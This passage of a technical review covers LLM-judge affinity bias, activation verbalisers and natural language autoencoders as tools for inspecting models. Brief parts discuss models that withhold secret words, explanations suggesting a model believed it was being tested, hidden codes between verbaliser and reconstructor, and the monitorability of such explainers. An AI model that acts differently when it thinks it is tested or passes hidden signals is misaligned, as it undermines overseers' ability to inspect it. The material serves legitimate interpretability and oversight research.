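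Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for a more general effect. They measured how similar two models are by comparing their answers. Their measure, called CAPA, is the amount by which two models agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{obs}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{exp}$ is the same quantity for two imaginary models that are equally accurate but otherwise independent. If every question has $K$ options, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct one, then

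$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{K-1}$$

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a value near 1 means they give nearly the same answers, including the wrong ones.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two questions, each with options A and B. On the first, A is correct, and the models give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. On the second, B is correct, but the models still favor A, with 0.8 and 0.6. The observed agreement is

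$$c_{obs} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3)+(0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4)\right] = 0.61$$

Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so the expected agreement is $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$, and

$$\kappa_p = \frac{0.61-0.505}{1-0.505} \approx 0.21$$

An older measure, which records only whether each model is right or wrong, would score this pair at 1, the maximum, because both models get the first question right and the second wrong. CAPA is lower because neither model puts all its probability on one answer, so answers drawn at random from their probabilities would differ 39 per cent of the time. When questions have more than two options, CAPA also distinguishes models that make the same mistake from models that make different ones.

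The main experiment used 9 judges, 39 other models and 8,707 exam questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure how similar each model was to each judge. The judges then marked the other answers right or wrong from their own knowledge, without an answer key.

Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, where accuracy was known, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

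Part of the correlation arises because models similar to a good judge are usually good themselves. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and statistically significant for every judge. Squaring these figures shows that similarity accounts for between 12 and 42 per cent of the variation in marks that accuracy leaves unexplained. The correlation was generally weaker for the larger judges, and weakest for Llama 3.3 70B.

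Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. The bias can arise without any liking for similar models, because a judge without an answer key has to compare each answer with its own and will therefore accept a wrong answer that matches its own mistake. The inflated grades that Kim and colleagues found, described earlier, arise in the same way. Goel and colleagues say they have shown only a correlation, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

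They also found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when the comparison included only models from different developers with roughly equal accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different model architecture didn't seem to reduce the similarity much. Explainers and scorers are usually among the more capable models available, so the trend suggests that choosing the best model for each role would increase the overlap between their errors.

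In a further experiment, the researchers trained stronger models on labels written by weaker ones. The stronger models improved more when the two had made different mistakes before training. This correlation remained, but was much weaker, after the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy. A weaker scorer from an unrelated family might likewise catch some errors that a stronger but more similar one would miss.

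### How far this applies to feature labels

There seems to be no published test of whether a scorer favors feature labels it wrote itself. The experiments on judges are therefore indirect evidence, and how informative they are depends on the scorer's task.

Detection and simulation scores depend on how accurate the scorer's predictions are. A preference for a label doesn't make those predictions more accurate, so self-preference can affect these scores much less than it can affect a comparison of two summaries.

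Labels would still score higher with their own scorers if those scorers read them more generously. Suppose a test has ten active texts, of which seven clearly fit the label and three are borderline, and ten inactive texts about football that plainly don't fit. A scorer that reads the label strictly gets 17 of 20 right, and one that reads it generously gets all 20. Harder inactive texts would reduce this advantage, because a generous reading would then produce false alarms. A score based on ranking the texts, such as the AUC, would also be less affected, since the borderline texts would probably rank above the football texts either way.

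Ratings are more exposed to a judge's preferences, because in some evaluations the score is simply the judge's rating of how good a label is or how closely it resembles a reference label. Familiarity could matter a great deal here, since an explainer's prior already favors familiar labels and a judge might favor them again. In the earlier example, two informative texts brought the odds of the familiar label against the unusual one down to 9 to 25. If a judge then multiplies those odds by nine because the familiar label reads more naturally, they rise to 81 to 25, and the wrong label wins with a probability of 0.76. This can happen whether or not the judge wrote the label, so using a different model as the judge would help only if that model favored different phrases.

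Recognition is probably the least important of these effects. Labels are short and follow fixed instructions, which leaves little room for an individual style. A scorer also normally sees one label at a time, and in that setting only GPT-4 recognised its own summaries at all. Short labels might still be recognisable, since GPT-4 could often pick out its own one-sentence summaries when it had a second one for comparison, and the models in *Know Thyself?* did worse on longer texts. The risk is greater if the scorer's context shows which model wrote the label. This could happen if a system asks a model to assess and revise its own label within one conversation, but starting a new conversation easily avoids it.

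Shared mistakes are more likely to matter than either recognition or familiarity, because they affect every kind of score. A detection scorer uses its own knowledge to judge whether a text fits the label, much as the judges in Goel and colleagues' experiment did to judge whether an answer was right. In the earlier health example, a scorer that treated popular myths as facts therefore gave the wrong label a higher score. Hiding the author's name or having another model reword the label wouldn't change this, since neither would correct the scorer's errors about health.

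The comparison with exam questions holds best for features whose labels require knowledge to apply. To apply a label about medicine, law or history, a scorer often has to know which statements are true. It needs very little knowledge to decide whether a text contains a semicolon, so two models could share many false beliefs and still check that label correctly.

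## Experiments in which the explainer and the subject know different things

When an explainer and a subject have learned the same things, an explanation doesn't show which model its content came from. Researchers have got round this by training one of the two models on facts that the other has never seen. Most of these experiments use verbalisers, the explainers that receive the subject's activations instead of example texts. Suppose only the subject has learned that an invented man likes skiing. If the verbaliser reports skiing, the information came from the subject, barring a lucky guess, but if it reports cricket because the man's name sounds Pakistani, that looks like projection by the verbaliser.

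Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran the most direct experiments of this kind. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. A verbaliser that conveys only what was in the subject's input is of little use, since the researcher already has the input.

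### What a verbaliser can do without activations

They tested two methods. The first was Patchscopes, the untrained method described earlier. They put the activation of a single token in place of the x in a prompt such as "The country of origin for x". They inserted it into each of the verbaliser's layers in turn, which gave 32 outputs for Llama 3.1 8B, and counted the question as answered if any output contained the right answer. The second method, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), inserts the activations of every input token, taken from one layer, into a verbaliser fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. It produces one output per question.

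Earlier studies had tested such methods on general knowledge. For instance, the subject reads a passage that mentions New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, and the verbaliser must name the country's currency. Li and colleagues gave the passage and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model, without any activations. The copy of Llama had an average accuracy of 0.64 over six kinds of question, compared with 0.64 for LIT and 0.38 for Patchscopes. With Mistral's Ministral model, the copy scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

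A verbaliser may be able to recover a passage it doesn't see. Another copy of Llama, trained to reconstruct the input from the activations of all its tokens, did so nearly word for word. Reconstructions from a single activation kept the form of the sentence but lost the details, so a team moving to "Pizza Hut Park" in 2005 became a team moving to the Emirates Stadium. An ordinary Llama that answered the questions from the full reconstructions again scored about 0.64.

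These results show that the older tests can't detect privileged information, but verbalisers may still convey some. A verbaliser that read the subject's knowledge of currencies perfectly would score the same as one that recovered the passage and answered from its own memory, because both models are Llama and know the same currencies. A verbaliser from another family could separate the two cases, but this barely worked. When Ministral read Llama's activations, LIT scored between 0.00 and 0.20, depending on the kind of question. Li and colleagues accept that their training may have been inadequate.

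The answer can also come from the question itself. In one example, a question about the New Zealand passage included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, and the LIT verbaliser agreed that it was "indeed the Shekel".

### Invented people

To give the models different knowledge, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a collection of biographies and interviews of 72 invented people. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and appears in 500 texts. The researchers fine-tuned a subject on these texts and ran it on the sentence "My name is" followed by a person's name. They then asked a verbaliser, which had not seen the texts, about the person.

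There are three versions. In the original, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. In the shuffled version, the researchers redistributed the same facts at random, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, both the names and the facts are invented. For example, Thexyx Wyryx comes from Lumina, eats Braiseroast and plays Prismcourt.

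With the original version, the LIT verbaliser named the right country for 72 per cent of people. This looks impressive until one considers that the name alone suggests the country, and an ordinary Llama that saw only the name was right 36 per cent of the time. (That figure is probably too low as a baseline, because the ordinary model tended to give long replies and the researchers only counted the first 20 tokens.)

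The shuffled version removes the hint. The table shows the LIT verbaliser's accuracy for three combinations of subject and answer key, with Llama as both subject and verbaliser.

| Attribute | Subject learned shuffled facts, shuffled answers | Subject learned original facts, shuffled answers | Subject learned shuffled facts, original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
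| Drink | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

The first two columns are almost the same. Teaching the subject that Mohammad Aziz is French made the verbaliser no more likely to say so. The last column gives the verbaliser's score for the same subject when its answers are checked against the facts that fit the names, which the subject had never been taught. That score is far higher, and Li and colleagues conclude that the verbaliser was answering from its own knowledge.

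The matching columns show that the verbaliser missed the new facts, but not where "Pakistan" came from. The subject is also Llama, and brief training on invented people is unlikely to have erased its older association between the name and the country. Its activations may well have contained that association, in which case the verbaliser was reporting something the subject represented. Subject and verbaliser started with the same prior, so the answer would be the same whether it came from the subject's activations or the verbaliser's own prior. The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the facts. The verbaliser was right about the original countries more often with the subject that had learned the wrong ones (0.94) than with the subject that had learned the right ones (0.72).

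Both methods scored 0.00 on every attribute in the fantasy version. The subject had learned these facts, since it completed sentences about them with an accuracy of 0.50 to 0.92. But to score, a verbaliser has to produce a word like "Prismcourt", which it has never seen, and "a court game" would count as wrong. A zero could therefore mean that the verbaliser extracted no information about the attribute, or that it extracted some but lacked the word for it.

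Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement by teaching the fantasy facts to the verbaliser and giving it activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been taught them. A verbaliser that reported only what the subject had learned would score zero. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. This is the clearest evidence of projection in the study, because the subject could not have held the facts in any form.

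### Guessing, and a weak probe

How much of that score is memory and how much is luck? For this experiment, the researchers used 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. A verbaliser that has learned the ten foods of the fantasy world and picks one at random will be right at least 10 per cent of the time. Patchscopes has more chances. If it makes $n$ independent guesses among ten equally common answers, the probability that at least one is right is

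$$1 - 0.9^n$$

which is 0.34 for four guesses and 0.97 for 32. The Patchscopes scores of 0.24 to 0.50 are what three to seven independent guesses would produce, so they require no memory of individual people. LIT has only one guess, and its average of 0.27 is harder to explain by luck unless some answers were much more common than others.

Whether the verbaliser remembered a person's favourite food or guessed one from the list, the answer came from its own training. Lucky guesses can raise the score, so it doesn't measure recall alone. The score also understates the problem, because it is only the share of invented answers that matched the verbaliser's training, and the subject could not have supplied any of the specific answers the verbaliser gave about these people.

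On the shuffled facts, Patchscopes did significantly better than the text-only baseline only for sports (0.24) and board games (0.27). The same allowance for guessing explains both results. When Li and colleagues prompted an ordinary Llama repeatedly, without activations, and gave it credit if any reply was right, it scored 0.19 on both topics. Patchscopes scores are also inconsistent. The average on the general-knowledge questions rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same tests one after another instead of in parallel.

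Another possibility is that the activations don't contain the fact, in which case no verbaliser could find it. A model can store a fact in its weights without retrieving it every time it reads a name, and "My name is Thexyx Wyryx" gives the subject no particular reason to retrieve anything about board games. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from an activation, on 160 of the 200 people and tested it on the other 40. Its accuracy ranged from 0.18 to 0.38. With ten equally common answers, chance accuracy would be 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.05 for 40 people. The three lowest scores, at 0.18 to 0.20, are therefore barely distinguishable from chance.

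The probe had only 160 training examples for activations of 4,096 numbers each, so its poor result doesn't show whether the activations contained the facts. The verbalisers' failure to report facts that only the subject had learned is therefore weaker evidence against them than their answers about people the subject had learned nothing about.

### Better-trained verbalisers

*Activation Oracles* is the main reply. The researchers trained verbalisers on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task of predicting the words before or after those whose activations the verbaliser received. They then tested the verbalisers on a rebuilt, 100-person version of the shuffled PersonaQA. They chose the shuffled version over the fantasy one because it breaks the link between names and facts but keeps ordinary vocabulary.

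The verbalisers had never seen the facts or the fine-tuned subject. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with full training. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35 per cent. Often only three to five people shared a given answer, so blind guessing would be right roughly 4 per cent of the time. The verbalisers do seem to have reported some facts known only to the subject, which rules out the strong claim that they can report only what they already know.

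Most answers were still wrong, and the verbalisers weren't trained to express doubt, so a reader can't tell which answers to believe. The verbalisers may not be the only reason for the low accuracy. The subjects answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55 per cent of yes-or-no questions, close to chance, which suggests that they hadn't learned the facts very robustly.

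A cleaner test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever saying it. The researchers asked the subject for the word, which it withheld, and gave its activations to the verbaliser. The verbaliser named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Recovering the input wouldn't reveal the word, because the input doesn't contain it. The secrets are common nouns, so the verbaliser doesn't need new vocabulary to name them.

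In another test, the verbaliser received the difference between a subject's activations before and after fine-tuning. Subtraction removes much of what the two versions share, including knowledge from their original training, so the difference should mostly reflect the fine-tuning. An AI agent using the verbaliser's output could usually identify roughly what the subject had been fine-tuned on, such as risky financial advice, but it did only slightly better than an agent that questioned the subject instead.

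The training of these verbalisers may itself cause projection. Some examples pair the subject's activations for a statement, such as "The city of Paris is in Italy", with the question of whether the statement is true. The correct reply depends on the facts, whatever the subject believes. When the subject is mistaken, this rewards the verbaliser for answering from its own knowledge. The verbaliser might then report that a subject rejects the myth that sugar causes hyperactivity when the subject accepts it.

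### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train natural language autoencoders without answer keys or any check on whether the generated sentences are true. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the reconstructor rebuilds the activation more accurately from its text. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the summaries it first learned from.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this rewards the wrong thing. A text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it falsely, much as a postman who knows the neighbourhood may deliver a letter correctly despite a wrong street name. Their example is audits in which explanations described the model as believing it was being tested. Making the prompts look more or less realistic moved this measure in the expected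 direction. But a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looked would respond in the same way, so the verbaliser could be describing that simpler state as a belief about being tested.

The explanations have nevertheless included information that wasn't in the text. Šekrst and Geld describe a case from the original study in which early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English-speaking users in other languages. The explanations indicated that the model was treating one such user as Russian, though nothing in the prompt suggested it. Following this lead, the researchers found faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the responses had not. A verbaliser that only recovered the prompt and added its own general knowledge would probably not have mentioned Russian.

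Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the comparison with a text-only baseline and got the opposite result from Li and colleagues. They gave Qwen3-8B either a document or an autoencoder's descriptions of the model's own activations on that document, and asked it to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

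This suggests that the activations held knowledge that the model could not report when asked directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both read only the documents, so the text contained clues that a capable enough reader could use. If a stronger model wrote the verbaliser's initial training summaries, as in the original method, the verbaliser could have learned from them to notice such clues, and the extra knowledge would then come partly from that stronger model.

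### How many claims are unsupported

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how often these explanations make claims that the source text does not support. A language model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the text the subject had read up to that point. Between 76 and 93 per cent of claims were unsupported or contradicted in four publicly released autoencoders, and between 78 and 84 per cent in three that the researchers trained themselves.

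The same explanations were informative enough that another language model, which saw only an explanation, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. In one example, the source sentence gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation is correctly about somebody's real name, but it gives that name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then as two other names.

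An unsupported claim can still describe the activation correctly. The measure compares claims with the source text, so if the subject had inferred something the text didn't state, as with the Russian user, a correct report of that inference would count as unsupported. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to find such inferences. Still, hidden inferences can hardly explain three different real names for one singer.

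Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether false claims in an explanation affect the reconstructor's output. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor turned the verbaliser's explanation and eight explanations of other activations back into activations. The right explanation gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons. A second test compared the right explanation with copies that had one claim changed to something absent from the conversation. The unaltered explanation gave the closer match only 60.2 per cent of the time in a sample of 35, which is consistent with chance given the standard error of 6.7 points.

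If the reconstructor can't detect a false detail, training will do almost nothing to remove it. However, the test is weak in treating the verbaliser's own explanation as the true one. If most claims in such explanations are unsupported, as Lek and colleagues found in other autoencoders, one more false claim might make little difference. The experiment also covers only one autoencoder.

### Prior or reward?

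Some of these inventions probably come from the verbaliser's prior. An activation may preserve the fact that the text gives a singer's real name but lose the name itself, and a model trained to write fluent, specific English will supply a plausible one. The verbalisers in the PersonaQA experiments similarly supplied a country to go with a name.

But the prior can't be the whole cause, because the claims become less reliable during training. Lek and colleagues combined unsupported claims and writing faults into one index and found that it rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in their three models. The verbaliser learns which words help the reconstructor during this training, but its prior about singers doesn't change.

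The reward can also fail to encourage true statements. If activations and reconstructions all have length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve from an explanation $z$ is

$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that could have produced $z$. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The statement "it is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the best achievable error is still 2 and the statement earns nothing. Lek and colleagues therefore gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewarded explanations that helped it remove the noise. Knowing that the direction is horizontal does help with that. The new reward kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported claims, which would be hard to explain if those claims came only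 from the verbaliser's prior.

Bazzani and Mossing changed the reward more directly. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, they added 50 rounds in which a language model judge rewarded claims that the text showed to be true and penalised those it showed to be false. Accuracy improved substantially and most other abilities held steady. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. The judge could only check claims against the text, so the method doesn't correct claims about what the subject believes or intends, which are the ones readers most need help with.

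Another possible cause is a private code between verbaliser and reconstructor, like the hidden signals in subliminal learning. Denamganaï had an uninvolved model reword the explanations without changing their meaning. This moved the reconstructions only 2.1 per cent as far as swapping in an explanation of a different activation would have, so a code that depends on exact phrasing seems unlikely in that autoencoder. However, rewording would normally leave invented names in place. Two of the false surnames in the Jonn Hart example, "Gellell" and "Ellzell", resemble "Grizzell", so they may preserve some information about the real name.

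The reward therefore seems to explain why false details persist and multiply. The verbaliser's prior probably influences which details appear, but that is a guess, because these experiments changed the reward and the length of training. Testing the prior's influence would require changing what the verbaliser knows, as in PersonaQA.

### Explainers that read example texts

Much of this doesn't transfer to the ordinary labeling pipeline. An explainer that reads snippets doesn't have to recover the words from an activation, so it has less occasion to invent a singer's name. It learns about the subject from which texts activate the feature and how strongly, so working from text alone is not a flaw. The pipeline can also test a label against the subject's activity on new texts, whereas a verbaliser's claim about one activation comes with no such test. Because explainers normally receive no reward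 for reconstruction, the rates of unsupported claims in autoencoders are not evidence about error rates in labels.

Direct access to activations doesn't necessarily produce better labels either. In a side experiment, *Activation Oracles* reports training a verbaliser on descriptions of SAE features. It became much better at describing them but did not surpass GPT-5 mini, which had written its descriptions from example texts. (Belinda Li and colleagues have found that models explain their own internals better than other models do, which is a separate question.)

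Ordinary labeling is most like the arrangement in which only the verbaliser knows the facts, because the explainer is usually larger than the subject and knows more. Suppose a small subject has a feature that responds to an old-fashioned style of drug name, and the ten snippets shown to the explainer happen to mention drugs that regulators later withdrew. The explainer may recognise this and label the feature "withdrawn drugs", though the subject never learned about the withdrawals. Testing the label on texts about withdrawn drugs with modern names, or about drugs with old-fashioned names that are still on sale, would expose the mistake, but testing it on random texts that don't activate the feature would not.

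## Experiments that change which model does the explaining

If shared training mostly helps an explainer, a model closely related to the subject should describe the subject's features better than an unrelated model does. Researchers can test this by keeping the subject and its features fixed and changing only the explainer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) did this with five explainers. Its privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own internals will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

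### Training a model to describe its own features

The explainers are verbalisers. Each one receives a feature as a vector $v$ from layer $\ell$ of the subject, with no example texts, and learns to write the label that an ordinary labeling pipeline gave that feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\left[\log p(E \mid \Pi_\ell v, \ell)\right]$$

where $E$ is the existing label and $p$ is the probability that the explainer gives to it. The matrix $\Pi_\ell$, called a projection, converts the subject's vector into one of the right size for the explainer. A copy of the subject needs no projection and can use the vector as it is.

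The subject was Llama-3.1-8B. The features came from a public collection of SAEs and the labels from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts machine-written labels. The subject stayed fixed, so even the "self-explainer" was a separately trained copy of it.

The researchers held back 1,550 features for testing and scored the new labels by simulation, which measures the correlation between predicted and real activity. They also tested the explainers on two kinds of vector not used in training. A full activation is the subject's whole state at one token. An activation difference is the activation for one sentence minus the activation for another that differs in one fact. The table gives the average correlations, multiplied by 100. All standard errors are below 1.

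| Explainer | Held-out features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the subject's copy | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned beforehand | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
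| Neuronpedia's labels | 43.3 | not available | not available |

The copy of the subject model did better than an unrelated model of the same size on all three tests. It also beat a Llama model almost nine times as large, except on held-out features, where the two performed equally if the researchers had first aligned the larger model. Li and colleagues conclude that matching the subject matters more than having more parameters. This is the best evidence so far that similarity between explainer and subject helps.

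### Coordinates or concepts

Two models can share a concept but represent it with different vectors. If Llama and Qwen both have a direction for idioms, nothing in their training makes the 4,096 numbers in Llama's vector resemble those in Qwen's. A copy of Llama can interpret Llama's vector immediately, while Qwen must first learn to translate it. The copy would therefore have an advantage in explaining Llama's features even if both models had the same concepts.

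The aligned version of the 70B model gives some idea of how large this advantage is. Before training it as an explainer, the researchers fitted its projection so that a converted activation from the subject came as close as possible to the 70B model's own activation on the same text. With this alignment, the 70B model's score on held-out features rose from 39.5 to 45.2, level with the subject's copy. Its whole deficit on features therefore seems to have come from how the subject's activations were converted.

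On the other two tests, alignment closed only part of the gap, a little over half for full activations and about two fifths for differences. The rest may be real privileged access, but a less crude alignment might have closed more of the gap. This one matched layers by number. The subject has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80, so the subject's last layers were paired with layers less than halfway through the larger model.

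The unaligned 70B model was also at a disadvantage because its projection started out random and the researchers trained the model with LoRA, which could make only limited changes to it. LoRA did not hurt the subject's copy, which scored 45.6 on features and 50.6 on full activations, but that copy did not have to translate another model's activations.

Qwen never received an aligned projection, so its low scores are hard to interpret. It learned to read feature vectors fairly well, but a translation learned from feature vectors alone may not work on full activations. An untrained copy of the subject, allowed five attempts, scored 43.3 on full activations, about twice as high as the trained Qwen. Since the copy had no training in labeling, its main advantage was probably that the vectors were already in its own coordinates.

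The amount of training each model needed fits the same explanation. After training on 1,024 features per layer, 0.8 per cent of the total, the Llama explainer had reached 71 per cent of its final score for similarity to the existing labels, while Qwen had reached 35 per cent. Li and colleagues speculate that a self-explainer needs so few examples because it can reuse mechanisms it already has for describing its activations in words.

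They also found that explainers tended to do better when their activations resembled the subject's. They treat this resemblance as a measure of privileged access, so the finding supports their account. But both of their measures compare activations in the subject's coordinates. A model that represented everything exactly as the subject does, but with the numbers in a different order, would score near zero. On the more direct measure, Llama-3-8B is 97 per cent similar to the subject and Qwen 0.1 per cent. Neither measure can show whether Qwen lacks Llama's concepts or stores them differently.

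The experiment provides little evidence that shared training text helps by itself. The 70B model was trained in much the same way as the subject, whereas Qwen came from another company and was trained on more than twice as many tokens, in 119 languages. Without alignment, both scored about the same on features, and Qwen did better on full activations. Llama-3-8B did as well as the subject's copy, but its activations are so similar to the subject's that the two models' weights are almost certainly closely related. Subliminal learning followed the same pattern, with far more transfer between copies of one model than between models that shared only training text.

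The model most similar to the subject is not always the best explainer either. When the subject was Gemma-2-9B, a judge model rated how closely each explainer's labels matched the existing ones. A copy of Gemma scored 43 per cent, its instruction-tuned version 57 and Llama 34. Instruction tuning seems to have helped more than an exact match with the subject. When Llama was the subject, its instruction-tuned version did slightly worse than the copy.

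All of this concerns explainers that read vectors. An explainer in the ordinary pipeline reads text snippets, which are the same for every model, so no translation between coordinate systems is needed. An explainer related to the subject model should therefore lose any advantage from shared coordinates when it works from text.

### Predicting what a change will do

Li and colleagues also tested explainers on questions whose answers come from running the subject, so no language model had to write a reference answer. In activation patching, the subject reads a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers, while they replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer must predict whether the subject's answer will change and, if so, to what.

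Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. When Qwen was the subject, Qwen got both parts right 64.0 per cent of the time and Llama 54.1 per cent. When Llama was the subject, Llama scored 48.6 per cent and Qwen 41.7 per cent. Without training, neither model scored above about 5 per cent on itself.

The researchers then trained self-explainers that never received the inserted activation. They had only the sentence and the place where the change was made. Qwen still scored 59.9 per cent on itself and Llama 45.2, which in both cases was better than the other model did *with* the activation. More than half of each self-explainer's lead therefore didn't depend on seeing the activation. (On the simpler question of whether the answer would change at all, Qwen with the activation did slightly better on Llama than Llama did without it.)

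A plausible explanation is that a copy of Qwen can use its own knowledge and habits to predict Qwen's answers, such as which city Qwen will place in which country and which wrong option it is likely to choose. The shared prior is useful here, but the explainer would then be relying more on its resemblance to the subject than on the subject's internal state. This would fail where the two models differ, as they did in PersonaQA after only the subject had learned new facts.

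The third task used no activations. The subject answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict what the subject would answer without the hint. The table gives the percentage of fully correct predictions.

| Subject | Llama explains | Qwen explains |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6 | 62.7 |

Qwen explained Llama much better than Llama explained itself, which contradicts the privileged access hypothesis as originally stated. Li and colleagues instead compare each explainer's results on the two models and find that each explained itself better than it explained the other. They suggest that privileged access still helps but that a large difference in ability can outweigh it.

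That comparison also depends on how predictable each subject is. The two subjects received differently worded hints, and removing the hint changed the answer on 67 per cent of Qwen's test questions but only 37 per cent of Llama's. It may be fairer to compare the two explainers on the same subject, where Qwen led by 48 points in explaining Qwen and by 15 in explaining Llama. Some benefit from matching probably remains, though the different questions could account for part of it. Llama had also learned little from its training, since it had already scored 21.0 at explaining itself beforehand.

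### Explainers that beat their training labels

The self-explainer learned the task entirely from Neuronpedia's labels, but on held-out features its labels scored higher than Neuronpedia's in simulation, 45.1 against 43.3. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a judge model had found no similarity between the two labels. They attributed only about 27 per cent to the explainer. In 43.5 per cent, Neuronpedia's label was wrong or vague, and most of the rest were mistakes by the judge or features too rarely active to describe well. These were the worst mismatches, so 43.5 per cent is not an estimate of how often Neuronpedia's labels are wrong in general.

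One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia labeled it "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", while the self-explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts. The wrong label looks like a projection error, in which a familiar topic replaces a grammatical pattern. It could also have arisen by chance if most of the sampled snippets came from technical documents.

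A second group of researchers obtained larger gains without changing the model's weights. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, gave each model its own feature vectors and trained only a small adapter that adjusts a vector before the model reads it. The simplest useful version is

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $h$ is the feature's vector, $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a fixed vector called the bias. For Llama-3.1-8B this amounts to 4,097 trainable numbers, compared with eight billion in the model.

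The researchers assessed the labels mainly by generation scoring. A language model writes texts to fit a label, the subject model processes them, and the score is the percentage of texts on which the feature is active at all. For Llama-3.3-70B, labels from the best adapter scored 69.7 per cent, while the labels used to train it scored 50.0. The adapter had an advantage because it produced six candidates for each feature and the researchers selected among them. When they gave the training labels a similar advantage by adding five paraphrases of each, the score rose to 60.4. The comparison may still favor the adapter, because its six candidates could differ in meaning, while paraphrases differ only in wording. Generation scoring also favors labels that are easy to write texts for. Detection scoring does not have this bias, and both adapters beat the training labels on it too.

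With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the results were closer. On one set of features, the best adapter scored 59.2 per cent in generation, compared with 56.1 for the paraphrased labels. On another set, the best adapter only matched the training labels in detection.

In an example that Pepper and colleagues admit they cherry-picked, the training label for one feature was "The assistant should complete a code snippet". 51 features shared this label, and only 2 per cent of the texts written for it activated the feature. All of the texts written for the adapter's label, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", activated it. Of the 4,541 features in that set, 30 failed completely with every version of the training label but succeeded completely with one of the model's own labels.

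Pepper and colleagues explain how an explainer can be better than the labels it learned from by comparing it to regression, where predictions from a fitted curve can be more accurate than the noisy data points behind it. If Neuronpedia mislabels one feature as technical jargon and another as sports news, no simple rule connects the two errors, so a small adapter can't learn them. But if the original explainer systematically labels features for popular health claims "established medical facts", the adapter or the trained explainer will learn to do the same. In the earlier formula $e_i = c + u_i$, training on many labels reduces the independent part $u_i$ but preserves the common part $c$.

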